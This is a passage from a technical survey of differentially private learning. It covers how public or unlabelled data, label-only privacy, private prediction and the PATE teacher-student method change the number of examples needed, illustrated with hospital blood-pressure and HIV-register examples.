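Partial knowledge of the distribution can take the place of public inputs. Suppose the hospital knows only that its distribution belongs to a certain family, and that a finite list C of distributions approximates every member of the family. *Private Hypothesis Selection* gives a method with two steps. The learner first uses private records to choose a distribution from C that is close to the true one, and then learns the rule as if that distribution were correct. If the two distributions differ by at most α/2 in the probability of any event, the substitution changes the error of any rule by at most α/2. For a constant success probability, the number of private examples is of order

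log|C|/α² + log|C|/(αε) + d·log(1/α)/(α²ε).

The terms with log|C| come from locating the inputs, and the last term comes from learning the rule. A variant of the first step under approximate differential privacy works for normal distributions on the real line, so a hospital that knew its readings were normally distributed could learn a cut-off privately without public data.

However, the family of distributions cannot be too rich. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) extends the log-star bound to learners that only have to succeed on a convex family, one that contains all mixtures of its members. For suitable classes, such a learner could be converted into a private learner for ordinary thresholds on K points, where K increases with the richness of the family.

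## How many public and private examples are still necessary

The cover algorithm needs roughly d/α public inputs for a class of VC dimension d. For blood pressure cut-offs, about 300 public readings are enough to find a substitute that matches the best cut-off to within α = 0.01. Public readings make an otherwise impossible problem easy, but five or ten are not always enough. Alon, Bassily and Moran proved that if a class has no private learner, the number of public examples must grow at least in proportion to 1/α.

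### Diluting the real population

The proof starts from a semi-private learner A that uses few public examples and builds a learner B that uses none. B is less accurate than A, but if B is still accurate enough, its existence contradicts the theorems about fully private learners.

Suppose A takes n private and u public examples, and that on every population its excess error is at most α with probability at least 96%. B receives private records from a population whose labels some rule in the class fits perfectly. It hides them among made-up records:

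1. Fix any distribution of inputs and toss a fair coin for each label. Call examples from this distribution dummies.

2. Build a private sample with n places. At each place, put the next unused real record with probability p = 1/(100u), and a dummy otherwise.

3. Build a public sample of u dummies.

4. Run A on the two samples and publish the rule it outputs.

On average this uses n/(100u) real records. B starts with n/(10u), ten times as many, so it runs out less than 1% of the time.

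B is as private as A because each real record enters the private sample at most once and never enters the public one. Changing one real record therefore changes at most one of A's private examples.

To bound A's error, suppose a share p = 1/(100u) of a mixed population is real and the rest are dummies. B's private sample has the same distribution as a sample from this mixture, but its public sample contains only dummies. Since u genuine draws from the mixture would all be dummies with probability (1 − 1/(100u))^u, which is at least 0.99, this substitution changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.01. A therefore misses its target on the mixture with probability at most 4% + 1% + 1% = 6%.

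The last step converts error on the mixture into error on the real population. Every rule gets half of the dummies wrong, so a rule with error e on the real population has error p·e + (1 − p)/2 on the mixture. The best rule has e = 0. An excess error of at most α on the mixture therefore means p·e ≤ α, and B's error on the real population is at most

α/p = 100·u·α.

(Alon, Bassily and Moran let A fail with probability 1/18 and conclude that B fails with probability at most 1/16. With these constants the sum comes out slightly above 1/16. Starting from 4% repairs this and changes nothing else.)

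Suppose someone offers the hospital a semi-private learner for cut-offs on the real line, claiming that it reaches an error of 0.0001 with five public examples and a million private ones. Then p = 1/500, and B needs 20,000 real records, of which about 2,000 end up in A's private sample. B's error is at most 100 · 5 · 0.0001 = 0.05, and it fails at most 6% of the time, both below 1/16. But Alon, Livni and colleagues proved that no number of private examples is enough to learn these cut-offs with an error of 1/16 and a failure probability of 1/16. So no such learner can exist, however many private examples it uses.

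The dilution works because a learner with very small error must do well even on small parts of the population. Only one example in 500 in the mixture is real, but a learner with an overall excess error of 0.0001 must still get 95% of the real examples right. Five public examples almost certainly include no real ones, so A has to find the cut-off for the real examples from private records alone.

### Public examples of order 1/α

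For any class of infinite Littlestone dimension, B's error bound must exceed 1/16. So 100uα > 1/16, which gives

u > 1/(1600α).

At α = 0.0001, at least seven public examples are necessary, while the guarantee for the cover method with a list for one target requires about 30,000. The constants differ greatly, but both numbers grow like 1/α.

The bound holds even when all the public examples are labelled, because the dummies in B's public sample have labels. At α = 0.01 and d = 1, a hospital with on the order of 10,000 labelled public examples would not need its private records. If it used private records to reduce that number, it would still need on the order of 100 public examples, labelled or not.

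For thresholds, the bound holds even without the random labels that prevent any rule from fitting the dummies. If all cut-offs are positive, every dummy can be a reading of 0 with the label no. Every rule then labels the dummies correctly, some cut-off fits the whole mixture, and the same calculation gives p·e ≤ α.

Under pure differential privacy, the reduction shows that if a class has a pure private learner, a semi-private learner needs no public examples. If the class has none, every pure semi-private learner needs more than 1/(1600α) public examples, so no class needs an intermediate number such as log(1/α). The proof must rule out classes that are privately learnable with error 1/16 but not with smaller errors. Alon, Bassily and Moran do this with a boosting theorem of Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, which turns a pure private learner with error 0.1 into one with any error. The representation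 dimension leads to the same conclusion, because it is finite whenever a pure private learner with constant error exists, and a finite representation dimension gives a learner for every α.

The boosting theorem does not make δ small enough for approximate privacy, so in 2019 the corresponding division of classes by whether they need public examples was incomplete. Bun, Livni and Moran's 2020 theorem completed it. Classes of finite Littlestone dimension need no public examples, and all others need more than 1/(1600α).

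A class can need public data under pure privacy but not under approximate privacy. For example, Feldman and Xiao use rules that answer yes on one line of a p-by-p grid. Placing the grids for all primes p side by side gives a class in which each rule picks out one line on one grid. This class still has Littlestone dimension 2, so it needs no public data under approximate privacy. Under pure privacy, the number of private examples needed grows without limit with p, so the class has no pure private learner and needs on the order of 1/α public examples.

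Every finite class has a private learner, so in principle it needs no public examples. The reduction still limits how much a few public examples can help, because B must have at least as many records as fully private learning requires. Stemmer and Tsfadia constructed classes of VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L that need on the order of L·log L private examples for an error of 1/10. If u is between 1 and 1/(1000α), B's error is at most 1/10, so its number of records, n/(10u), must be at least on the order of L·log L. The semi-private learner then needs at least on the order of u·L·log L private examples, which grows without limit as L does. With about log(1/α)/α public inputs, the number of private examples needed no longer depends on L.

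This is consistent with the fact that a single non-blank public input makes Stemmer and Tsfadia's own population easy. A semi-private learner must also succeed when that population is only a small share of a larger one, and then a short public sample usually contains nothing from it.

### Closing the gap on the public side

The cover algorithm's public sample is larger than 1/α by a factor of log(1/α), and it also grows with d. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues remove the logarithm by using a list built for one target, so the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant when d and β are fixed.

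Hopkins, Kane and colleagues use a learner that may publish a rule outside the class. Proper learners, which must choose a rule from the class, need an extra factor of log(1/α) examples for some classes even without privacy. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues conjecture that, for any class with no private learner, a proper semi-private learner needs at least as many public inputs as an ordinary proper learner needs labelled examples in the realizable case.

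Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye found a class that needs on the order of d/α public examples. A rule in the class has a cut-off for each of an input's d measurements and labels the input "yes" only if all d pass.

The proof hides one hard threshold problem among d. Suppose a semi-private learner handles all d cut-offs with u public examples. To use it on the hard problem, we assign that problem to one of the d measurements at random and make up a problem of the same kind for each of the others. Every example involves only one measurement, and the rest are set to a value that passes every cut-off. The real problem is indistinguishable from the made-up ones, so the learner's error on it is usually of the same order as its average error. But only u/d of the public examples concern that measurement, and the 1/α bound applies to them. So u must be at least of order d/α, or else the learner needs on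 the order of d·log* N private examples, where N is the number of possible values of each measurement.

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye leave open whether every class of VC dimension d and infinite Littlestone dimension needs d/α public examples. Some need far fewer. For example, suppose an input is either a blood pressure reading or one of d − 1 named diagnoses, and a rule consists of a cut-off for the readings and a free choice of yes or no for each diagnosis. The VC dimension is d, and the Littlestone dimension is infinite because of the cut-offs. The learner knows the diagnoses in advance, so it can list all 2^(d−1) choices without public data. It needs public inputs only to find candidate cut-offs, and about 1/α are enough for any d. So the number of public examples needed depends on how much of the class is hard to learn privately, not just on the VC dimension.

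### Private examples when the input distribution is known

Even if the hospital had unlimited public inputs and so knew the input distribution exactly, it would still have to protect the private records while learning the labels.

The packing proof for point functions failed with public inputs because each target had its own population, and so its own public sample. It works again if all the targets share one input distribution and only the labels change.

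In the earlier population, 2% of patients carry gene variant x and everyone else carries a harmless one. Either x causes the disease, or the cause is a variant that nobody in this population carries. The inputs, and therefore the public sample, look the same in both cases. A rule with error at most 1% must answer correctly at x.

Suppose k of the n private records carry x. The data sets for the two cases differ only in the labels of these k records. Let f be the probability that the learner answers wrongly at x, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same in both cases. The learner then answers yes at x with probability 1 − f in one case and f in the other. Group privacy limits the ratio of these probabilities to e^(εk), so

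f ≥ 1/(1 + e^(εk)).

If the learner's error probabilities in the two cases differ, the same bound holds for their average. On average k is 0.02n, and because the right-hand side is convex in k, the average failure probability is at least 1/(1 + e^(0.02εn)). To keep it below 5% with ε = 0.1, the hospital needs n ≥ ln(19)/0.002, or about 1,470 records. For this population and 64-bit codes, the packing bound without public data was about 10,900 records, and the cover algorithm succeeds with about 3,800.

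Approximate privacy barely changes this. At n = 1,470 the two data sets differ in about 29 records, and with δ = 10⁻⁶ group privacy adds a term below 0.0002.

For a class of VC dimension d, take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Give d − 1 of them equal shares of a total probability of 10α, where α is at most 0.1, and give the rest of the probability to the last one. Toss a coin for the label of each rare input. The same calculation applies to each of them, and each appears on average 10αn/(d − 1) times in the sample. A learner with error at most α in 95% of cases can mislabel, on average, at most α + 0.05 · 10α = 1.5α of the population, or 15% of the patients with rare inputs. This requires

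n ≥ 0.17·(d − 1)/(αε).

In the agnostic case, learning also requires on the order of d/α² examples without privacy, even if the input distribution is known. The private sample size must therefore be at least of order d · max{1/α², 1/(εα)}. For classes of constant VC dimension, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues attribute a bound of this form to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning* (Chaudhuri and Hsu, 2011), which studied learners that need to protect only the labels; the argument above also changes only labels.

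The cover algorithm uses log(1/α) times as many private examples, a factor of about 4.6 at α = 0.01. Nobody knows whether this factor is necessary.

### Answering many queries at once

A hospital may want to publish many statistics instead of one rule, such as the share of patients at or above each possible blood pressure reading. Researchers call this query release. Each query is a yes/no rule from a class, and every published answer must be within α of the share of the population that satisfies its rule. The records need no labels. Without privacy, about d/α² records are enough, but for cut-offs on the real line, no private algorithm can do this with any number of records.

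Bassily, Cheu and colleagues (2020), in *Private Query Release Assisted by Public Data*, adapted the cover algorithm to this problem. With 120 public readings, it works as follows:

1. Build the same list of 121 cut-offs as for learning. Any other cut-off gives nearly the same share as a listed one.

2. The listed cut-offs divide the line into 122 cells. Replace each private reading with a fixed representative of its cell. Readings in the same cell get the same answer from every listed cut-off, so this changes none of the answers.

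3. Run private multiplicative weights, a method of Hardt and Rothblum for finite problems. It begins with the guess that all cells are equally likely and corrects the guess whenever a noisy comparison with the data shows that it answers some query badly.

4. To answer a query that is not on the list, use the answer for the listed cut-off with the same pattern on the public readings.

For a general class, the number of cells depends on the dual VC dimension p, which is the size of the largest set of rules for which every pattern of yes and no answers occurs at some input. For thresholds p is 1, and it is always below 2^(d+1). Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm uses d/α public records and d^1.5·√p/(εα²) private ones. With the private records, the hospital therefore needs only about d/α public records instead of d/α².

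The factor √p has no counterpart in learning. Bassily and colleagues show that public data cannot always remove it. In their example, each record holds one person's answers to p yes/no questions, and query j is the share of people who answered yes to question j. The dual VC dimension is p, but the VC dimension is only about log₂ p. Any algorithm for this problem needs either on the order of 1/α² public records or, up to logarithmic factors, √p/α private ones.

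The proof uses a 2015 tracing attack by Dwork and colleagues. If an algorithm publishes accurate answers to all p questions from too few records, an attacker can use the answers to test whether a given person is in the data. For a suitable population, the attacker almost never accuses an outsider but correctly identifies at least t/2 people in the data, where t is of order 1/α². If fewer than t/2 records are public, at least one of those people must have a private record. Some person with a private record is therefore accused with probability at least 1/(2n). If we replace that record with a fresh person's, the probability of accusing the original person drops to at most 1/n². Privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 1/(4n) does not allow this drop once n is at least 11.

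Suppose the hospital wants the frequencies of a million genetic variants to within 0.05. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it needs 20,000 private records (√p/α) if it has no public ones, and having far fewer than 400 public records (1/α²) barely reduces that number. About 5,500 public records would be enough to answer every question without any private data. The hospital needs so many private records because it publishes a million facts about the same people. Locating the inputs plays no part, since everyone knows that a record is a string of a million yes/no answers. A learner publishes only one rule, and with the exponential mechanism the number of private records needed to choose one from a list of p grows only with log p.

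Query release, like learning, needs at least on the order of 1/α public records for any class of infinite Littlestone dimension, however many private records there are. Bassily and colleagues convert a query-release algorithm for a class into a semi-private learner that uses the same public sample but more private records, and the reduction lemma then applies to that learner.

### Replicable learning with a shared pool

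The lower bound on public examples also applies to replicable learners, whose two runs output different rules with at most a small probability ρ. The pool of unlabelled inputs that both runs share serves as the public sample. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye turn a replicable learner with such a pool into a semi-private one by splitting the private records into batches and running the learner on each batch with the same pool and the same coin tosses. Most runs then output the same rule, which a private vote can publish. They repeat the procedure a few times with fresh pools in case one pool fails. For a fixed failure probability, this increases the number of public inputs only by a constant factor, so the pool must contain on the order of 1/α inputs for every class of infinite Littlestone dimension. For the class with d cut-offs, it must contain on the order of d/α, even if its inputs have labels.

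For every class of VC dimension d, each run needs d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, however large the pool is. For linear rules on ten measurements, with d = 11 and α = ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.2 million, compared with 1,100 for ordinary agnostic learning.

The upper bound comes from choosing a rule from the list. The logarithm of the list's length is about d. The known replicable method needs a number of examples proportional to the square of this logarithm, while the exponential mechanism needs a number proportional to the logarithm itself.

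Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye show that the squared dependence on d is unavoidable. They take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and give each input's label its own slight bias towards yes or no. Learning then amounts to finding which way each of d coins is biased. Doing this replicably takes about d/(ρ²α²) tosses of each coin, and each labelled example is a toss of only one coin, so learning needs about d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples.

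## Privacy for labels only, private unlabelled data and private prediction

The lower bounds do not apply to a learner with public unlabelled data because premise 2, that everything the learner sees needs protection, no longer holds. Three other settings are easy to confuse with this one. Label-only privacy protects the labels but not the inputs, so premise 1 fails. In private prediction, the learner answers queries without publishing a rule, so premise 4 fails. Private semi-supervised learning gives the learner plenty of unlabelled data but still protects that data, so all the premises hold and the lower bounds still apply.

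Suppose a hospital keeps a register of people with HIV. Each record holds a patient's viral load at diagnosis and whether their first treatment later failed. The hospital wants to choose a cut-off and predict failure for patients whose viral load is at or above it. Knowing that someone is on the register reveals that they have HIV, so the hospital has to hide who is on it as well as how their treatment went.

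### Protecting only the labels

Let x be the list of inputs in the training set and y the list of their labels. A learner A is label-private if, for every x, all y and y′ that differ in one label, and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x, y) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x, y′) ∈ E].

The inputs are the same on both sides, so the definition does not limit what A reveals about them.

The cover algorithm needs almost no change. Beimel and colleagues build its list from the inputs in one part of the training set, ignoring their labels, and use the other part to choose from the list. If some cut-off fits every patient, the earlier calculation for α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 1 still applies, with 185 records used to build the list and 340 to choose from it. These 525 records are enough even if viral load can be any real number, a case in which the task is impossible with full privacy.

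For a class of VC dimension d and constant β, Beimel and colleagues' proof gives a sample size of order d·log(1/α)/(α²ε). The proof allows the list to contain 2^n rules for n inputs. Sauer's lemma gives a much shorter list, which reduces the sample size to order d·log(1/α)/(αε).

In 2011, Chaudhuri and Hsu proved that, for some very simple classes on continuous data, every fully private learner with finitely many examples fails on some input distribution. They proposed two ways around this result. One is to require privacy only for the labels. The other is to use a reference distribution chosen without looking at the private data, in which case the number of examples needed depends on how close the reference is to the true input distribution.

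They also proved a lower bound for label-private learners in terms of the doubling dimension. The distance between two rules is the share of patients on whom they disagree, and the doubling dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of half the radius needed to cover any ball of rules. It is 1 for cut-offs on a continuous population, because the cut-offs within distance r of a given one span at most 2r of the patients, and two balls of radius r/2 cover them. The doubling dimension depends on the input distribution, whereas Beimel and colleagues showed that the VC dimension alone gives the right order for learning on every distribution. The lower bound of order d/(αε) for learners that know the input distribution also applies here, because its proof changes only labels. The algorithm above is therefore within a factor of log(1/α) of optimal in the realizable case.

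How much accuracy does a hospital gain by giving up the privacy of the inputs? Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, answered this for problems in which the probability of each label varies smoothly with k measurements. They distinguish two models. In the central model, a trusted hospital collects the true records and randomises only what it publishes. In the local model, each patient's data are randomised before they leave the patient. For two labels whose probabilities change at a bounded rate, and with no further assumption about how often they are nearly tied, the excess error shrinks with the number of records N as follows, up to logarithmic factors:

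| | Labels protected | Whole records protected |
|---|---|---|
| Central model | N^(−1/(k+2)) + (εN)^(−1/(k+1)) | the same |
| Local model | (ε²N)^(−1/(k+2)) | (ε²N)^(−1/(2k+2)) |

With ten measurements in the local model, halving the error requires about 4,000 times as many records if only the labels need protection, and about four million times as many if the inputs do too. In the central model, protecting only the labels improves on protecting both by only a constant factor.

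Label privacy makes an impossible problem easy for the cut-offs but gains little in the central result, because Zhao and colleagues assume that the patients are spread over the whole range of possible inputs, with a density that never falls below a fixed level. This drops premise 3, so a learner can divide the range into small cubes before it sees any data and privately choose a label for each cube. The gain is small because replacing a whole record changes the counts in at most two cubes, while replacing a label changes them in one. Label privacy helps most when the learner doesn't know where the inputs lie.

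Label privacy is not enough for the HIV register. The candidate cut-offs are patients' viral loads, so the published cut-off may be one of them, and anyone who knows that patient's viral load can infer that the patient is on the register. Even a learner that published every viral load on the register would satisfy label privacy. Beimel and colleagues consider label privacy reasonable when everybody already knows who is in the data, but not in general.

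Any semi-private learner yields a label-private one. The label-private learner splits its labelled records into two parts, deletes the labels from the first part to form the public sample, and uses the second part as the private sample. Changing a label in the first part has no effect, and the semi-private guarantee covers a change in the second. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) applies a single efficient construction to both settings.

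The converse fails because a label-private learner may reveal the inputs of all its labelled records, which a semi-private learner must hide. Public inputs can't replace those records because they have no labels. For cut-offs on the real line, a label-private learner needs no public data, while a semi-private learner needs on the order of 1/α public examples. The hospital would have to get those viral loads from people willing to be known as HIV patients. It could then hide everyone else's membership of the register as well as their outcomes.

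### Unlabelled data that still need protection

Labels can be much more expensive than inputs. The hospital may already have thousands of viral loads on file but need a laboratory test to find out whether a treatment failed. In private semi-supervised learning, the learner receives n records, only m of them labelled, and satisfies differential privacy with respect to all n. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* shows that m can be as small as the VC dimension, up to factors that depend on α, β and ε.

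The total n can't fall in the same way. Given n labelled records, a private learner could ignore all but m of the labels and run the semi-supervised algorithm. Every lower bound for private learning therefore applies to n, including the log-star bound for thresholds and the bound of order L·log L from *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (2022) notes that no n is large enough for cut-offs on the real line. Cheap unlabelled data therefore solve the hospital's problem with laboratory costs, but the hospital still has to locate the inputs privately.

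A learner can reduce the number of labels it needs by running the cover algorithm on synthetic inputs, which it generates privately from the unlabelled records. Any two rules in the class must disagree on about the same share of synthetic inputs as of real inputs. The synthetic inputs then replace the public sample, and the labelled records serve as the private sample.

The synthetic list has on the order of d·log(1/α)/α² entries. A standard method picks it with the exponential mechanism from all possible lists of that length, and the logarithm of their number is the length times log|X|, where X is the set of possible inputs. For constant β, the learner therefore needs on the order of

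- d·log(1/α)/(α³ε) labelled records, and
- log|X| times as many unlabelled ones.

The factor log|X| now affects only the number of unlabelled examples. Under pure privacy, no method that works for every class can remove this factor, because some classes require a total sample of order d·log|X|.

The second method, LabelBoost, starts from any private learner that needs n labelled records and generates most of those labels itself. It lists the patterns of labels that concepts in the class can produce on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled set, uses the exponential mechanism on the labelled set to choose one, and relabels both sets with it. By Sauer's lemma, the logarithm of the list's length grows only like d times the logarithm of the number of records, so a small labelled set can be enough to label a much larger one. For d = 1, a 10% error on the labelled set and a 5% chance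 of failure, 300 labelled records are enough to label about 60,000 others. After at most about log* n rounds, the set is large enough for the original learner.

The hospital can't publish the rule used for relabelling, because the list it came from depends on protected inputs, but it can pass the relabelled records to the private learner. Changing one record changes the chance of choosing any given pattern of answers on the other records by at most a factor of 4e, or about 11. If the same pattern is chosen before and after the change, the two relabelled sets differ in at most one record, which the private learner protects. Relabelling thus adds at most 3 to ε. LabelBoost makes up for this by keeping only a random one in a hundred of the records in each round.

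The number of labels falls to order d·log(1/(αβ))/(αε), while the total number of examples rises only to order n/ε. The method has since helped reduce the total too. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* fixes the coefficients of a linear rule one at a time and relabels the data after each step so that some linear rule still fits them. For k measurements, this lowers the best bound with a log-star dependence from order k^5.5 to k^2.5.

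The hospital could save more laboratory tests by choosing whom to test. Without privacy, binary search finds a cut-off with on the order of log(1/α) labels instead of 1/α. But the choice depends on the viral loads on the register, so the patients who get a call, or anyone watching the laboratory, may learn something about the others. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* proves that if the sequence of requests must also be private, learning a cut-off again takes on the order of 1/α labels.

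Private semi-supervised learning is enough to protect the register, because its guarantee covers every viral load, labelled or not. But the register must include as many patients as the hospital would need if it tested all of them.

### Answering queries without publishing a rule

The hospital could also keep the rule on its own server. A doctor would send a patient's viral load and receive a yes or a no. Dwork and Feldman proposed this setting, private prediction, in 2018 and showed that one query can be answered with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. The server splits its records into groups, trains an ordinary rule on each and answers the query with a noisy majority vote. Each patient affects only one vote, and the rules can have different cut-offs. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) covers the agnostic case,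 where one answer takes on the order of d·log²(1/α)/(αε) + d/α² examples. The second term is the number of examples agnostic learning needs without privacy.

Each further answer uses up more of the privacy budget, and with standard accounting T answers take on the order of d·√T examples. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023), in *Private Everlasting Prediction*, asked whether a fixed training set could support an unlimited number of answers. They proved that if the server relies on its training set alone, it needs about as many examples as a private learner. The proof turns such a server into a private learner:

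1. Query the server at random inputs until every possible input has come up at least once.

2. For each input, pick one of the recorded answers at random. Together these answers form a rule.

3. The rule's expected error is at most the server's error α, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 8α with probability at least 7/8. The rule is also private by post-processing.

Keeping the rule secret is therefore not enough to avoid the lower bounds when the number of queries is unlimited. The server needs new information, and Naor and colleagues take it from the queries, which are unlabelled inputs from the same population. Later answers therefore depend on earlier queries, so the queries need privacy protection too.

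Their definition uses an adversary who prepares two versions of the data that differ in either one training record or one query. The adversary may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, and sees every answer except the one to the query that differs. What the adversary sees must satisfy approximate differential privacy. The answer to a patient's own query may depend freely on that patient's reading, because only the answers to other people must hide it. The server must be private for any queries, but accurate only when they come from the population.

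In each round, the algorithm answers queries by noisy majority vote, with a technique that uses up the privacy budget mainly on close votes. At the end of the round, it relabels the queries with LabelBoost, because the voted answers may not fit any single rule in the class, and uses them as the next training set. The allowed error halves each round, so the total error stays bounded over any number of rounds. A training set of size s splits into about s/d groups, which can answer roughly (s/d)² queries. The next training set is larger than s only if s exceeds about d², so the initial sample is of order d², up to logarithmic factors.

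This number does not depend on the set of possible inputs, so a constant number of records is enough for cut-offs on the real line. But the constant is very large, since the formula in the proof begins with a factor of 88 billion.

Online learning gives further evidence that publishing a rule in itself makes private learning harder. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, 2026) compares a learner that publishes a rule before each of T rounds with one that publishes only its answer to the current query. The simplest case has three inputs and three rules, each of which answers yes at one input. Most rounds carry a harmless example at input 3, and a few carry an informative one at input 1. Without privacy, one mistake is enough to learn the label at input 1. The learner that publishes rules shows its prediction at input 1 in every round, so it can't react sharply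 to one informative example without revealing when that example arrived. For constant ε and δ of about 1/log T, this learner makes at least on the order of (log T)^(2/3) mistakes, while the learner that publishes only answers needs to make at most on the order of (log log T)². Similar bounds hold for every class of finite Littlestone dimension at least 2.

Naor and colleagues' accuracy guarantee assumes that queries come from the population. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) drops this assumption. In the comparison below, d is the VC dimension, and the bounds omit constants and, in some rows, logarithmic factors.

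| Who chooses the T queries | Are queries protected? | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone (standard accounting) | no | d·√T |
| An adversary who reveals them all at the start | no | d·log T |
| Random draws from the population | no | d^1.5 |
| Random draws from the population | yes | d² |
| An adversary who fixes them in advance and reveals them one at a time (Yan) | no | d^3.5·log^3.5 T |
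| An adversary who reacts to the answers, for linear rules on d measurements (Yan) | no | d^5.5·log T |

An adversary can exhaust the privacy budget by asking queries on which the vote is close. Yan's server answers such a query with a coin toss and then keeps only the rules that agree with the answer. The answer may be wrong, but about half of the groups had an accurate rule that agreed with it, so accurate rules remain. If the adversary fixes the queries in advance, the class produces at most about T^d patterns of answers on them, and each coin toss has at least an even chance of eliminating half of the remaining patterns. After on the order of d·log T close votes, only one pattern is left, and no later vote can be close.

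The error may rise slightly with each close vote, so every group has to measure errors to within about α/(d·log T). For fixed α, this takes on the order of d³·log² T records per group. Spreading the privacy budget over all the close votes takes about √(d·log T)·log T groups, and multiplying the number of groups by the records per group gives the bound in the table. For d = 1 and ignoring constants, this bound is smaller than √T only when T exceeds about two billion queries.

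For the HIV register, the choice between these methods depends on whose data need protection. Doctors would query the server only about people with HIV, so a leaked query is as harmful as a leaked record. In Yan's method, a close vote on one patient's viral load changes which rules the server uses for everyone afterwards, and the privacy guarantee does not cover that patient. Yan leaves open whether a server can also protect the queries and still answer an adversary's queries with overhead polylogarithmic in T. Naor and colleagues' method protects both the people in the register and the people queried, but the hospital has to run the server for as long as anyone needs predictions, and no other hospital can have a copy of the rule.

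## Algorithms that can be run: noisy voting and optimisation oracles

With 120 public blood pressure readings, the cover algorithm only has to score 121 cut-offs on the private records, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. But for a class of VC dimension d and n public inputs, the list can contain about (n/d)^d rules, so its length grows exponentially with d. For example, linear rules on ten measurements can label 7,400 randomly scattered points in about 3 × 10^32 ways. A computer scoring a billion rules a second would need about 10^16 years to score them all.

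Ordinary learners can find a good rule without listing them all. If some plane separates the yes cases from the no cases, linear programming finds one directly, and for messier data people use heuristics such as gradient descent. The exponential mechanism generally has no such shortcut, because it gives every rule some chance of being chosen and needs all the scores to compute those chances. Private learners that run on rich classes therefore use an ordinary learner as a component and add noise either to its answers or to the problem it solves.

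### Teachers and a student

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, added noise to the answers. They called their method private aggregation of teacher ensembles, or PATE. It works as follows:

1. Split the private records into separate groups and train an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each group. Any training method will do.

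2. Take a public input without a label and let each teacher predict the label. Each prediction counts as one vote.

3. Add random noise to the number of votes for each label, and release only the label with the highest noisy count.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a limited number of public inputs.

5. Train a new model, the student, on the public inputs and the released labels, and publish it. Keep the teachers secret.

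The teachers are not themselves private and may memorise patients' records. The student depends on those records only through the released labels, so by post-processing anyone may inspect its parameters and query it without limit, without further privacy loss.

As in private prediction, the teachers only have to agree on one input at a time, not on a whole rule. If a hospital's teachers have cut-offs between 138 and 142, they all give the same answer for a patient at 160.

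### What one label costs

Suppose that 200 of 250 teachers vote yes on a public input and 50 vote no. The hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 40 to each count. The difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation 40√2, about 57, and no wins only if this difference exceeds the lead of 150. The probability is

½ · erfc(150/80) ≈ 0.4%,

where erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the tail probabilities of the Gaussian distribution.

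Replacing one patient's record changes at most one teacher's vote, so the count becomes 199 to 51 at worst. The probability of releasing "no" then rises from about 0.40% to 0.44%. If the teachers had split 125 to 125, replacing the record could have raised that probability from 50% to 51.4%.

We can compare the two cases using the logarithm of the ratio between the released answer's probabilities before and after the change, averaged over the possible answers. Over many labels, the privacy loss depends roughly on the sum of these averages. The average is about 0.00002 for the 200-to-50 vote and 0.0004 for the even split, so the even split loses about seventeen times as much privacy. In the clear vote, the replacement makes the wrong answer 11% more likely, but that answer hardly ever appears.

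Each released label reveals a little more about the hospital's private records, so the total privacy loss grows with the number of labels. In the 2016 experiments, the noise came from a Laplace distribution of scale 20, which gives pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 per label whatever the votes are. Standard accounting then gives a total ε of 5.8 for 100 labels and about 26 for 1,000. Papernot and colleagues instead calculated the privacy loss of each label from the actual votes, and obtained totals of 2.04 and 8.19.

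An ε calculated from the votes depends on the private data, so publishing it reveals something about that data. The 2016 experiments reported it without noise. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed how to publish a noisy version, which raised the paper's estimates of ε by less than half.

Adding teachers reduces the privacy loss from each label, because the winning label's lead grows with the number of teachers while one patient's data can still change only one vote. But each teacher then trains on fewer records, and beyond some point the teachers become too inaccurate to agree.

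### Experiments

The 2018 method also withholds a label when the teachers disagree. Before releasing a label, it adds noise to the highest count and checks whether the result reaches a threshold. In an experiment with 250 teachers, the threshold was 200 and the noise had standard deviation 150. The check needs this much noise because it uses some of the privacy budget on every input, including those it rejects. The noise makes the filter crude: a highest count of 130 passes about 32% of the time, and a unanimous vote about 63%. But the check saves privacy budget on close votes, and the student loses little because those votes often produce wrong labels. A second version also skips inputs on which the student's prediction already matches the teachers'.

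The two papers tested PATE on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers in street photographs (SVHN), census records (Adult) and images of 150 printed symbols (Glyph). The table gives ε and the student's accuracy, with δ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ depending on the size of the data set.

| Data | Laplace noise, every query answered | Gaussian noise, selected queries | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
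| MNIST | ε = 2.04, 98.0% | ε = 1.97, 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | ε = 8.19, 90.7% | ε = 4.96, 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | ε = 2.66, 83.0% | ε = 1.90, 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | ε = 4.3, 72.4% | ε = 0.84, 73.2% | 82.2% |

In the 2016 MNIST experiment, the average teacher was right about 84% of the time and the noisy vote about 93%. The student reached 98% with 100 released labels, while the best differentially private result from noisy gradient descent at the time was 97%, at ε = 8. The student could surpass its teachers because it also trained on thousands of unlabelled images, which show how digits cluster by shape. Papernot and colleagues warn that this may work less well for data such as medical records, whose categories were not designed to be easy to tell apart.

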